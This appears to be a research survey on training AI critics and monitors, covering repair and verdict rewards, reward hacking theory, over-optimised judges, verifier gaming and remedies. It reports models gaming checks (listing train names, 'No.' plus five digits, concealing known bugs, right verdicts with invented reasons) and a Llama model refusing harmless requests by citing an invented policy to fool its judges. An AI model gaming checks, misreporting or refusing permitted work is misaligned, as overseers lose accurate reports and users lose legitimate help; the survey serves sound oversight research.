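The critic started as a copy of the generator, and at first its critiques seldom led to a fix, so the researchers began with supervised fine-tuning. They ran each program, showed the model the test results as a hint and had it write a critique, then trained it to write the same critique without the hint. They then used reinforcement learning, with a training set of 18,820 problems.

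The results below are for CodeContests, a set of hard programming problems. The last two columns are percentages of all programs.

| Critic | Correct after revision | Wrong programs fixed | Right programs broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.88% | – | – |
| Untrained | 8.36% | 2.30% | 1.82% |
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 8.36% | 3.52% | 3.03% |
| With the repair reward | 11.76% | 4.73% | 0.85% |
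| With the repair reward, five rounds | 16.24% | 9.21% | 0.85% |

The repair reward clearly helped, and much of the gain came from breaking fewer correct programs. The 0.85% in the last column is a share of all programs, and only 7.88% were correct to begin with, so the critic still led the generator to break about one correct program in nine. The same critic also raised the success rate of a stronger generator, GPT-4o, from 20.6% to 25.5% over five rounds.

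A repair reward needs no human raters, and it measures whether a critique helps the agent succeed. But a critic can also earn full credit by writing out the solution for the agent to copy. *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes* acknowledges that this can be the best strategy on self-contained problems. Its method is meant for tasks that need searches or other tools. On MuSiQue, whose questions require evidence from several passages, its critic raised a small model's success rate from 21.6% to 46.9%.

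*Steer, Don't Solve* (2026) calls the copying "backseat driving". When Claude Opus 4.6 was the critic and was prompted to write detailed critiques, there were 23 cases out of 50 in which more than 30% of the lines in the final code change came directly from the critique. That is fine if the aim is working code, but an overseer who wants to know what was wrong with the original may learn little from a replacement program.

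### Why repair rewards made critics timid or pushy

Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Critique-RL*, examined what such rewards teach a critic about the original answer. They used Qwen2.5-3B as both the actor, which answers school mathematics problems, and the critic. They first trained the actor to follow critiques faithfully, then froze it. Let $c(y)$ be 1 if the original answer $y$ is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let $c(y')$ be the same for the revised answer. They tried three rewards:

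$$r_{\text{repair}} = c(y'), \qquad r_{\text{improvement}} = c(y') - c(y)$$

$$r_{\text{correction}} = \begin{cases} 1.0 & \text{if a wrong answer becomes right} \\ 0.2 & \text{if a right answer stays right} \\ 0 & \text{if the revised answer is wrong} \end{cases}$$

With the repair and improvement rewards, the critic became conservative. The actor changed fewer right answers to wrong ones but didn't get much better at fixing wrong answers. With the correction reward, the critic became aggressive, so the actor fixed more wrong answers but kept changing right ones to wrong ones. Under all three rewards, the critic got better at recognising either right answers or wrong ones, and worse at recognising the other kind.

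An invented example shows how the rewards could produce this. Suppose 66% of the original answers are right, which is about Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy on these problems. If the critic approves an answer, the actor keeps it. If the critic objects, the actor corrects 20% of wrong answers and makes 40% of right ones wrong. The table gives the average reward in each case and, for comparison, a verdict reward, which is 1 when the critic correctly judges whether the original answer is right.

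| Case | Repair | Improvement | Correction | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer, critic approves | 1 | 0 | 0.20 | 1 |
| Right answer, critic objects | 0.60 | −0.40 | 0.12 | 0 |
| Wrong answer, critic approves | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong answer, critic objects | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 1 |
| **Average if it always approves** | 0.66 | 0 | 0.13 | 0.66 |
| **Average if it always objects** | 0.46 | −0.20 | 0.15 | 0.34 |
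| **Average if it judges perfectly** | 0.73 | 0.07 | 0.20 | 1 |

A critic that can't yet tell right answers from wrong ones has to treat them all alike, and under the repair reward it scores higher by approving everything than by objecting to everything. The improvement reward only subtracts $c(y)$, which is fixed before the critic writes anything, so the advantage of approving stays the same. That is presumably why the two rewards produced similar critics. The correction reward cuts the penalty for making a right answer wrong to a fifth, which makes objecting to everything slightly better.

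More generally, if the actor fixes a share $f$ of wrong answers and spoils a share $s$ of right ones, objecting has the higher expected repair reward when the answer's chance of being right is below $f/(f+s)$. Under the correction reward, the threshold is $f/(f+0.2s)$. In the example, these thresholds are 33% and 71%, so a critic trained on the correction reward should object even to some answers it thinks are probably right.

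A perfect judge gets the highest average under every reward in the table, so none of them discourages good judgement, but they reward it only slightly. Perfect judgement earns 0.07 more than blanket approval under the repair reward and 0.34 more under the verdict reward. The repair reward is also noisy, because the actor fails to fix the mistake after four out of five correct objections to a wrong answer, and those objections earn nothing.

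### Verdict first, then repair

Xi and colleagues therefore split the training into two stages of 500 steps each. In the first, the critic's reward is 1 if its verdict on the original answer is correct and 0 otherwise, with a penalty for drifting from the fine-tuned model. In the second, the reward is

$$c(y') + \beta_1\,\mathbf{1}[\text{verdict correct}]$$

with a penalty for drifting from the critic that the first stage produced. The paper gives $\beta_1$ as 0.2 in one place and 0.9 in another, but reports that the results are not sensitive to it.

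With Qwen2.5-7B, Critique-RL raised accuracy by an average of 9.02 percentage points on three familiar kinds of problem and 5.70 points on two unfamiliar ones, compared with using no critic. The researchers also trained a critic with CTRL's method, which is a fairer comparison for the two-stage design.

| Problems | No critic | CTRL's method | Critique-RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 45.7% | 53.9% | 58.4% |
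| GSM8K | 75.7% | 81.4% | 87.7% |
| AQuA | 63.4% | 65.0% | 65.8% |
| SVAMP (unfamiliar) | 80.3% | 85.1% | 89.7% |
| TheoremQA (unfamiliar) | 19.4% | 21.1% | 21.4% |

The average gain over CTRL's method is 3.9 points on the familiar problems and about 2.5 on the unfamiliar ones. The order of training seems to matter less than having a verdict reward at some stage. With the 3B model on MATH, skipping the first stage lowered final accuracy from 48.6% to 47.6%. Keeping that stage but dropping the verdict reward and the drift penalty from the second lowered final accuracy to 47.3% and the accuracy of the critic's verdicts from 82.8% to 77.7%.

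*Learning the Loop, Not Just the Page* (Meng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests the idea on web development. It trains a critic to read a web page's code and predict which requirements the page meets, with browser tests supplying the answers. For the first 15 updates, the critic's reward is its balanced accuracy on those requirements, rescaled so that approving everything earns 0 when a page meets some and fails others. After that, the reward also includes how much the page's test score improves when a model acts on the critique. In the paper's experiments, the two signals worked better together than either did alone. The same model writes, criticises and repairs the pages, so its overall gain of 11.3 points on the WebRise benchmark doesn't show how much came from better critiques.

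### Judging well and helping well

CTRL and Critique-RL both measured how well their critics judged the original output and how often the revised output succeeded. A critic's ability to judge outputs and its ability to guide revisions can improve almost separately.

| Training step | Judging the original | Success after revision |
|---|---|---|
| CTRL, supervised fine-tuning | F1 from 61.2 to 68.6 | 8.4% to 8.4% |
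| CTRL, repair reward | F1 from 68.6 to 69.1 | 8.4% to 11.8% |
| Critique-RL on MATH (3B), verdict stage | Accuracy from 66.5% to 78.7% | 44.2% to 45.9% |
| Critique-RL on MATH (3B), second stage | Accuracy from 78.7% to 82.8% | 45.9% to 48.6% |

Supervised fine-tuning with known test results made CTRL's critic a better judge without helping the generator. The repair reward then made its critiques much more useful but hardly changed its judgement. In another test, Xi and colleagues paired their 7B critic with a stronger reasoning model on TheoremQA. The critic's verdicts were right 51.1% of the time, compared with 24.4% for a critic trained only with supervised fine-tuning, but the model's final accuracy was just 0.6 points higher.

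A critic can correctly label an answer wrong without finding the mistake, or describe the mistake in a way the actor can't use. It can also help the actor improve without judging answers well, for example by suggesting a safer method for every problem. A monitor mainly needs to judge accurately, because its user wants to know whether the agent cheated and will usually respond by stopping the agent or examining its work. Good repair advice matters more for a critic that works alongside an agent.

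### Inserted bugs and natural bugs

Inserting bugs gives exact labels for training a critic, but a reward for verdicts can still favor the wrong verdict. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) made one change to each short Python program so that it failed a hidden test. A model that called a program correct received $b$ without any check. A model that called it buggy had to give an input that exposed the fault, and received $r$ if the input worked. If the model's inputs work with probability $p$, it receives $pr$ on average for reporting a bug in a faulty program, but always receives $b$ for calling the program correct.

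When $pr/b$ was 0.95, two small code models almost stopped reporting bugs. At a ratio of 2, they recognised correct programs about as often as before training. At 3, they found around 90% of the bugs but called about half of the correct programs buggy. In a similar logic task, a classifier fitted to the model's internal states before training could still tell the cases apart after the model stopped reporting them (AUROC 0.92 to 0.99). So a model can learn not to report a case even when its internal states still contain the information needed to identify it.

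Natural failures are more like the ones a critic will see in use than deliberately inserted bugs are. *SWE-Critix* (2026) trains a model to predict whether a coding agent's run succeeded, with a reward of 1 if the prediction matches the unit test results and −1 if it doesn't. The agents make the mistakes themselves, so the critic can't succeed by recognising the habits of people who insert bugs. However, if the tests pass a faulty run, the critic is still rewarded for calling it a success.

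Bug reports from real projects have larger gaps. *PROBE* (2026) collected 2,457 bugs from 20 software projects and estimated that maintainers would fix 5,200 within five years or 9,400 within ten. A critic that found all the bugs in either estimate and nothing else would appear to be right only 26% to 47% of the time, because the rest have not been recorded yet. Counting every unrecorded finding as a false alarm would train the critic not to report real bugs. The recorded bugs are also uncertain. In a sample of 100, a human check rejected 12 and a model rejected 17, but both rejected only six of the same bugs.

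### What a human reader needs

People have limited time to check a critic's claims. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe a code reviewer that OpenAI trained as part of GPT-5-Codex. They want it to report findings that maximise

$$P(\text{correct})\,C_{\text{saved}} - C_{\text{check}} - P(\text{incorrect})\,C_{\text{false alarm}}$$

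Suppose a finding takes 10 minutes to check and a false alarm wastes another 5. If the bug would waste an hour later, the comment is worth making when it has at least a 23% chance of being right. If the bug would waste 12 minutes, the chance has to be at least 88%. A typo that would waste less than 10 minutes isn't worth mentioning even if the critic is certain.

OpenAI chose a code reviewer that misses more bugs but raises fewer false alarms, because developers ignore a noisy tool. Trębacz and colleagues argue that a critic used as a reward during training should instead accept more false alarms to catch more bugs, since false alarms are more tolerable there and the critic may have extra information about the task. Developers changed their code after 52.7% of the comments from OpenAI's deployed reviewer. This is evidence that they took the comments seriously, but it doesn't prove the comments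 were right, since a developer can make a needless change or ignore a real bug.

None of the three rewards directly measures whether a critique helps a person reach the right decision faster. CriticGPT's raters could recognise a good critique quickly because they had planted the bug themselves. An ordinary reader has to check whether the critique is true, which may be hard even when those raters could easily see that it was right.

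With a repair reward, the critique's reader is a model, and what helps one model may not help another. In *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes*, a small model gained most from suggestions about what to search for, while a larger one gained most from being told to stop searching and answer. Neither kind of advice has to explain anything, but a person deciding whether to trust the agent needs the evidence, the likely consequences and some idea of what the critic didn't examine. Without that last part, the person can easily mistake a short critique for a sign that nothing else is wrong.

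Rewarding only the verdict leaves the text of the critique almost unconstrained. According to *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), models trained only on outcomes tend to write superficial, formulaic critiques that miss the main issue. Adding a reward for resembling human critiques raised the number of different adjectives and verbs from 1,633 to 4,436, though a varied vocabulary is weak evidence of a better critique. *Sphinx* (2026) rewards a code review for covering a checklist prepared for the task and reduces the reward if the review is too long. This reward is closer to what a reader wants, but a review earns no credit for finding a real problem that the checklist's makers overlooked.

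Evidence that the reader can run, such as a test, may help more than a better-written critique. *ExecCritic* (2026) trains a model to write tests that reproduce a reported problem, and rewards tests that separate correct fixes from incorrect ones. A developer can run such a test instead of judging an argument, although someone still has to check that it tests the right thing.

Designers can also measure the reader's decisions directly. McAleese and colleagues gave contractors two solutions to a hard programming problem, one of which passed its tests, and 20 minutes to pick the right one without running any code. Critiques from an early version of their critic did not help significantly. A designer could use the accuracy of these choices as a reward, but each label would take a skilled person up to 20 minutes. A weaker model could replace the reader at much lower cost, but the critic would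 then learn what persuades that model.

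## Rewards earned without the intended behaviour

A critic that has learned what persuades a weak model is rewarded whether or not its critique is right. This can happen under any reward that differs from what the designer wants. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) worked out how small that difference can be while still allowing it.

### When the reward rises and the real goal suffers

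Let $J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi)$ be the average reward that training pays a policy $\pi$, and $J_{\text{true}}(\pi)$ the average reward the designer would pay with full knowledge. Skalse and colleagues call the two rewards hackable if the available policies include some $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') > J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi') < J_{\text{true}}(\pi)$$

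Their example is a robot that can clean three rooms, each worth 1 to the owner. If the robot earns 1 for the attic, 1 for the bedroom and nothing for the kitchen, it can never earn more by switching to a set of rooms worth less to the owner. If it earns a reward only for the attic, it earns more by cleaning just the attic (worth 1 to the owner) than the other two rooms (together worth 2), so the rewards are hackable.

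Even the safer scheme fails once the robot can act at random. Cleaning only the attic earns 1 and is worth 1, while cleaning the kitchen every day and the attic on nine days out of ten earns 0.9 and is worth 1.9. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that if a policy can choose its actions with any probabilities, two rewards are unhackable only if one of them is constant or they rank all policies identically. This is because an average reward is a sum weighted by how often the policy takes each action, and a small change in those frequencies can almost always raise one reward's sum while lowering the other's.

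Language models choose their words probabilistically, so the result is a problem for both kinds of reward. Suppose a designer values a correct verdict and a true reason at one point each, but a program can check only the verdict. Monitor A gives a correct verdict with a true reason on 80% of runs, so it is worth an average of 1.6 points per run to the designer. Monitor B gives correct verdicts on 90% of runs but true reasons on only 40%, so it is worth 1.3. The program still gives Monitor B the higher reward. Preference labels create the same kind of gap between what evaluators approve and what is true.

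The theorem shows only that a harmful shift is possible, not whether training will lead to it or how much harm it would do. Its definition is also strict. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses a less strict one, in which reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy has a lower true reward than the policy it started from. By that definition, a monitor whose accuracy rises from 60% to 80% and then falls to 75% hasn't hacked its reward, though its designer would have preferred to stop training at 80%.

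### Over-optimising a learned reward

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured where such a peak occurs. Because asking people would have cost too much, they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its labels for 100,000 pairs of answers. They then optimised a language model against a proxy and scored its answers with the gold model. The proxy's score kept rising, while the gold score rose and later fell.

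The researchers measured how far the language model had moved from its starting point as $d=\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{init}})}$, which uses the same divergence that RLHF penalises. They tried both reinforcement learning and best-of-$n$ selection, which simply picks the highest-scoring of $n$ answers. The gold scores followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta\log d)$$

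where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted to each setup. Setting the derivatives to zero puts the peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$ and $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$. Best-of-$n$ selection has lost its entire gain by twice the peak distance, and reinforcement learning by about 2.7 times. The best-of-$n$ curve, fitted with up to 1,000 answers per prompt, went on to predict the results for 60,000.

Larger proxies and more labels gave better gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Designers of specialised monitors could face this problem, since they may have only a few thousand expert labels. However, the experiments used models from the GPT-3 family, and newer models may need fewer labels.

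The same curve appears without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits methods such as DPO when win rates judged by GPT-4 are used as the gold score. Correcting for answer length did not stop win rates from declining, and may have made the decline worse.

### A judge that reasons before it scores

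Many developers now use a language model as the judge instead of a reward model. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the gold-standard design with such judges. The gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, which scored answers to ordinary requests from 0 to 9. The researchers trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters to give the same scores, using about 164,000 examples. Some of these judges gave a score immediately. Others reasoned first, and most of those had started their training by imitating the gold judge's written reasoning.

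Each judge then supplied the reward for training small chat models for up to 1,200 steps. The agreement figures below come from fixed answers, on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance-level agreement.

| Judge that supplied the reward | Agreement with the gold judge | Gold judge's view of the trained chat models |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Improved, then got worse |
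| 14B, no reasoning, with the gold judge's rubrics | 89.7 | Improved, then got worse |
| 4B, reasoning, reinforcement learning only | 85.1 | Improved, then got worse |
| 4B, reasoning, imitation first | 85.9 | Improved throughout |
| 8B, reasoning, imitation first | 89.3 | Improved throughout |

A judge's agreement on fixed answers is a poor predictor of how well it will work as a reward. The two 4B judges differ in agreement by less than a point, but only one of them led to high gold scores when used as the reward. Larger non-reasoning judges delayed the decline in gold scores but did not prevent it.

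With the reasoning judges, gold scores rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then sharply. The researchers read the answers of a Llama-3.1-8B model trained this way and found that it earned high scores by refusing harmless requests, citing an invented policy that forbade them, and adding an assessment that praised the refusal. It did this consistently across more than 100 examples. The researchers rewrote the gold judge's instructions several times to warn against this strategy, but the judge still gave it high scores.

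GPT-4.1, which played no part in training, did too. On the creative writing section of Arena-Hard, a benchmark that GPT-4.1 judges by comparing pairs of answers, the Llama model scored 89.6%, close to the 92.4% of OpenAI's much stronger o3. Chat models trained from two Qwen models did not do as well there, so this training doesn't always produce the trick.

Liu and colleagues conclude that reasoning judges are more effective, meaning that they produce models the gold judge scores highly. For oversight, their failure seems worse than that of the non-reasoning judges. Falling gold scores at least exposed the non-reasoning judges' failure, whereas a designer who trusted the gold judge would have released the Llama model. The reasoning judges probably acquired the gold judge's blind spots by imitating its reasoning, so a model that learned to fool them could also fool the gold judge.

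### Wrong answers that a program accepts

A checking program can reward unintended behaviour if it checks too little, even though it has no preferences for a model to exploit. Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, gave models descriptions of trains, said which ones went east, and asked for a general rule, such as "a train goes east if it carries a red car". The program checked only whether the rule gave the right direction for the trains in the question, so a model could pass by listing the eastbound trains by name.

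The researchers detected this by testing each answer a second time with the trains renamed. Renaming breaks an answer that lists train names but not one that gives a rule, such as one about red cars. Across 1,000 tasks, GPT-5 took the shortcut 4 times and GPT-5 nano 368 times. For GPT-5 mini, the count rose from 0 at low reasoning effort to 32 at medium and more than 80 at high. Across all models, 458 shortcuts were on the harder half of the tasks and 40 on the easier half.

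Helff and colleagues say that models trained with verifiable rewards take these shortcuts and other models don't. Their comparison supports this only weakly, because GPT-5 nano alone accounts for about three quarters of the shortcuts, two of the three Olmo models trained with verifiable rewards took none, and the researchers had to assume how OpenAI trained its models. Their training experiment is much stronger evidence. They trained two copies of Olmo-3-7B for about 500 steps, rewarding one with the original check and the other with the renamed check. The two scores diverged at around step 250 in the first copy, ending about 3.5 points apart on a 10-point scale, but did not diverge in the second.

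A program can also check one requirement perfectly and ignore the rest of the request. In *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) studied requests with an added constraint, such as including exactly five numbers. Given that constraint, DeepSeek V4 Pro replied with the word "No." and five digits, which passed the check. Language-model judges scored this answer 2 out of 10, compared with 9.33 for the same model's reply without the constraint. When the researchers trained five small models with the constraint check as the reward, the share of constraints met rose from 27.0% to 44.9% on average, and the quality of the answers fell from 4.51 to 2.96. A monitor rewarded for naming a file and quoting a line of the log could similarly pass its check by quoting any line.

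#### What the training record can't show

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, looked at how accepted errors spread. If the program accepts a share $p$ of answers and a share $q$ of those are wrong, the share of correct answers is $p(1-q)$, assuming the program never rejects a correct one. Correctness therefore falls whenever

$$p\,\dot q > (1-q)\,\dot p$$

where the dots mean rates of change. For example, if acceptance rises from 60% to 90% while the wrong share of accepted answers rises from 30% to 60%, correctness falls from 42% to 36%. The designer sees only the rise from 60% to 90%. In the researchers' simulations, the starting point made a large difference. Correctness improved when 10% of accepted answers were wrong at the start, improved and then declined at 30%, and declined throughout at 50%.

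They also prove that the problem can't be detected from the training record alone. They compare two worlds with the same checking program, one where every accepted answer is correct and one where some are wrong. Training produces the same prompts, answers, rewards and gradients in both, so any alarm computed from the record goes off equally often in both, however detailed the log is. The proof applies only to monitors with no other information about correctness. It doesn't cover someone who reads an answer and understands the task, because that person has such information.

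In a language-model experiment, Moya and colleagues had Qwen2-0.5B replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules, and a program checked only the last two digits of each answer. Each prompt also contained a hint with the right last two digits and wrong earlier ones. After reinforcement learning, the program accepted 99.4% of the answers, but only 2.2% were correct. The researchers had deliberately designed the experiment to elicit this error, and had included examples of it in the earlier fine-tuning, so the result shows that such a large gap can occur but not how common it is.

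### Why a leaky check sometimes does little harm

Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, got a very different result with a check that nobody had sabotaged. Zhang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter coding model on 250 Python problems from MBPP, a public benchmark. One version earned its reward by passing the benchmark's original tests, about three per problem, and the other by passing a separate set of about 105 tests per problem. Zhang registered the main analysis in advance and repeated the training with five random seeds.

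The original tests inflated the reward by 8.4 points. But on new problems, the model trained on the larger test sets scored only 0.20 points higher than the one trained on the original tests, with an upper bound of 0.75. Zhang examined 2,821 rewarded programs that failed the larger test sets and confirmed that about 48% were wrong. The share of these wrong programs did not grow during training, and untrained models already made the same mistakes. The experiment used small models and lasted 400 steps, so it doesn't rule out problems in longer runs.

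Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, offer an explanation for these conflicting results. In theory, reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving away from the starting model multiplies the probability of every accepted answer to a question by the same factor. If a model starts out giving the right answer 10% of the time and a wrong but accepted answer 2% of the time, one in six of its accepted answers is wrong both before and after training.

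Real training differs from this because the model uses the same weights for every question. When a wrong answer is rewarded on one question, the update also makes that answer more likely on others, and when it is rejected on another question, the update makes it less likely again. A mistake therefore tends to fade if it passes on only one question, but can spread if it passes on all of them.

Li and colleagues tested this on 64 multiplication problems with a network of about 100,000 parameters. The checking program accepted one wrong answer per problem throughout, so its error rate never changed. When each problem had a different accepted wrong answer, 2.5% of accepted answers were wrong after training, down from about 13%. When all 64 problems had the same accepted wrong answer, 16% were wrong on average, though this varied a lot between seeds and depended on the learning rate. This difference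 disappeared when each problem had its own copy of the network.

They then compared two repairs to the program that removed equally many errors. Removing the mistake that all problems shared left the network 8 points more accurate than removing the scattered ones, and 38 points more accurate at a higher learning rate. The network is tiny, and nobody has measured how widely shared the accepted errors were in the larger experiments. The account still fits those experiments, since each of Zhang's weak tests let through different wrong programs, while listing the trains works on every train problem.

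If the same is true of oversight models, a designer should worry less about a few mislabelled runs than about one generic report that a judge accepts for every run.

### How oversight models can do it

#### Explanations that suit the scorer

Transluce's neuron explainer is rewarded when a second language model can use its description to predict a neuron's activity. A reader asked whether the explainer might be learning to write descriptions that sound good to the second model but not to people. The Transluce co-founder replied that the predictions still have to be accurate. He acknowledged that the explainer could gain by tailoring its descriptions to the second model, and said this was probably happening. But he also pointed to a comparison of model-written and human-written descriptions, in which the higher-scoring ones seemed better when the researchers spot-checked them.

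This is a decent defence, since a description must carry information about the neuron to score well, but it doesn't show how much of the score comes from style. Scoring the descriptions with a second predictor, kept out of training, would give an estimate. If training raises the score from 0.50 to 0.70 with the usual predictor but only from 0.50 to 0.55 with the new one, about three quarters of the gain comes from the explainer adapting to the predictor it was trained with.

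#### Clues left by the planting procedure

A monitor trained on planted misdeeds can learn to recognise the procedure that produced them. For example, the detector that Wen and colleagues tried was almost perfect on planted sabotage but no better than chance on errors that arose in training. The clue can be as simple as a certain style of comment. If 90% of planted runs and 5% of honest ones contain it, a monitor that looks only for that style gets an AUROC of 0.925.

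A simple text classifier that counts words, without analysing what the code does, is a good baseline for checking whether a monitor has learned more than surface clues. If the classifier scores nearly as well as the monitor, the designer has little evidence that the monitor has learned anything deeper. The monitor may still use different clues from the classifier, but the test can't show whether it does.

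The remedy is matched negatives, which are honest runs put through the same procedure without the misdeed. If the planting tool rewrites a file to delete a test, it should also rewrite files in honest runs and leave the tests alone. In the example above, the comment would then appear equally often in both groups, and the score of a monitor that relied on it would fall to 0.5.

*Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) comes close to this. Its benchmark, TRACE, has 517 coding conversations, 249 of them benign. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote each benign conversation by starting from a specific hack and leaving it out, but in a way that a reader has to think to be sure it is absent. The same model wrote the hacked conversations, so its general style helps less in telling the two kinds apart than it would if the benign ones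 came from another source.

TRACE is hard. GPT-5.2, the best model tested in early 2026, scored 45% when it read conversations one at a time and 63% when it could compare several (the score is an average F1 over the hacked and benign classes). Models had the most trouble with hacks that depend on what the code means rather than how it looks. But none of these models had trained on TRACE, and a monitor trained on thousands of such conversations could still find a difference between a hack and its negation that a human reader would miss.

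#### One judge's quirks

Like the chat models that Liu and colleagues trained, an investigator that searches for harmful advice, or a critic rewarded by a model's ratings, may find a phrase or format that its judge overrates. A second judge helps only if it has different weaknesses. The same trick worked on both GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b, possibly in part because both come from OpenAI. A judge from another developer would be a better choice, though no choice guarantees different weaknesses.

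Hidden checks, which are kept out of the reward, don't share a judge's weaknesses. For example, a program can check whether the file a report mentions exists, or whether a quoted line appears in the log. If the judge's scores rise while the share of real quotations falls, that is a sign that the model is earning reward without the intended behaviour. A check stops being an independent test once the designer adds it to the reward, so it makes sense to hold some back.

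Reading samples is the simplest check, and it exposed the Llama model. A trick that turns up in 3% of reports will appear at least once in 100 random samples about 95% of the time, but the reader still has to recognise it. An absurd refusal is obvious, but the reader has to open the files to discover that a plausible account describes something that never happened.

#### Right verdicts with invented reasons

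A reward for correct verdicts gives full credit to a correct "yes" even when the explanation that follows is made up. Suppose a monitor gives the right verdict on 90% of runs that contain tampering, but its reports name the right file on only 60% of those runs. Then at least a third of its correct verdicts came with reports that failed to name the right file. A program can count these cases when the tampering was planted, because the designer knows which file changed.

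A monitor can name the right file without having based its verdict on it. To check, the designer can adapt the renaming test for trains by changing details that shouldn't matter, such as file and variable names, and seeing whether the verdict stays the same. The designer can then restore the deleted test in the record and leave everything else unchanged. A monitor that relied on the deletion should now output "no". If it still outputs "yes", it was probably responding to something else, such as the difficulty of the task, the agent's tone or, in a monitor trained on successful exploits, the passing tests.

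### What the remedies achieved

Designers can look for flaws in a checking program before training. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) proposes fuzzing the program, or feeding it many bad answers to see which ones it accepts. Zhang did a version of this with the model's own mistakes, sampling 16 programs for each problem before training and counting those that passed the original tests but failed the larger set. These counts predicted where training would later reward errors, with a rank correlation of 0.80, but not how much damage the errors would do, which turned out to be small. The method also requires a stricter check, which designers don't have for many oversight questions.

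The oldest remedy used during training is to penalise the model for moving away from its starting point. Gao and colleagues found that this had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early, though they warned that the result might depend on their settings. In the multiplication experiment, when each problem had its own accepted wrong answer, a strong penalty lowered accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1% because it kept training from eliminating those answers.

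#### Gradient regularisation

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, penalise something else. They argue that many hacks sit on sharp peaks, where a small change in the answer, such as some odd formatting, brings a large jump in reward. A real improvement in quality is less likely to behave like that. So they maximise

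$$J(\phi) - \gamma\,\lVert\nabla_\phi J(\phi)\rVert^2$$

where $\phi$ stands for the model's weights and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty. The gradient $\nabla_\phi J$ is large where small changes to the weights would change the reward a lot, so training favours flatter ground. The model can move as far from its starting point as it likes.

The first row of the table gives win rates against reference answers, as judged by a small GPT-4.1 model. The other rows give accuracy on GSM8K school mathematics problems, with either a program or a 1.5B language model supplying the reward.

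| Reward and model | Before | No penalty | Penalty for moving away | Gradient regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference reward model, 3B | 26.3% | 44.2% | 52.8% | 59.2% |
| Checking program, 0.5B | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| Language-model judge, 0.5B | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| Language-model judge, 1.5B | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

In the last row, training without a penalty almost destroyed the 1.5B model's ability to solve the problems, even though the judge had the correct answers. The penalty adds little to the total computation. In the researchers' experiments on harder mathematics problems, it increased the time for a training update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, while generating the answers took 7.4 seconds.

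Gradient regularisation works against some hacks, but there is no reason to think it works against all of them. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that it could steer a model towards a flat but wrong solution. A vague report that a judge accepts in almost any wording seems to be one. The method failed in one of Moya and colleagues' simulations, where accepted errors became more common, as they did with no correction.

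#### Adding information about what was missed

Other remedies add something that the original reward left out. Yoon and colleagues measure how likely the starting model would have been to give the same answer if the user had made the request without the constraint. By this measure, an answer such as "No." and five digits is very unlikely. Rewarding likelihood directly only taught the models to repeat predictable phrases, so the researchers set a range for each prompt. It runs from the likelihood of the starting model's own answer with the constraint to the likelihood of its answer without it. A response within the range gets a small bonus if it meets at least one constraint, and any response above the range gets nothing.

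With this reward, the models met 34.6% of constraints, up from 27.0% before training, and answer quality was 4.59, about where it began. The gain in constraints met was less than half the gain from the plain reward. The method also assumes that the starting model already answers the plain request well. That is reasonable for a chat model but doubtful for an untrained monitor, whose natural answer may be what needs to change.

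Moya and colleagues audit accepted answers to find out whether they are correct. Their method pushes the model away from the errors found, but only in directions that don't change how fast the overall acceptance rate grows, so probability removed from wrong answers has to go to correct ones. On the digit task, auditing every accepted answer brought correctness to 97.2%, and auditing a random quarter brought it to 95.2%, compared with 2.2% for ordinary training.

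Auditing a quarter of the answers was enough because the model kept making the same mistake, so each audit also gave evidence about the unchecked answers. An oversight model that makes many different mistakes would presumably need a larger share audited. In the digit task, a program could also do the auditing. Auditing a monitor's explanation may require a person to open the agent's files and work out what happened, and a training run can produce hundreds of thousands of explanations. Designers could start with reports that the judge rates highly but a hidden check rejects, as long as they also audit some reports at random, since only the random audits will find an error that passes every check.

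## Testing oversight models on behaviour that was not simulated

A monitor that passes every check its designer built can still fail on misbehaviour that nobody planted. Such natural cases are hard to collect. METR (2025) built MALT, a collection of 10,919 agent runs on software and research tasks, partly by searching old runs for odd scores and telltale words. METR's staff found 103 natural cases of reward hacking and no severe sandbagging. To get enough examples of sandbagging and sabotage, they prompted models to misbehave and got another 1,505 runs.

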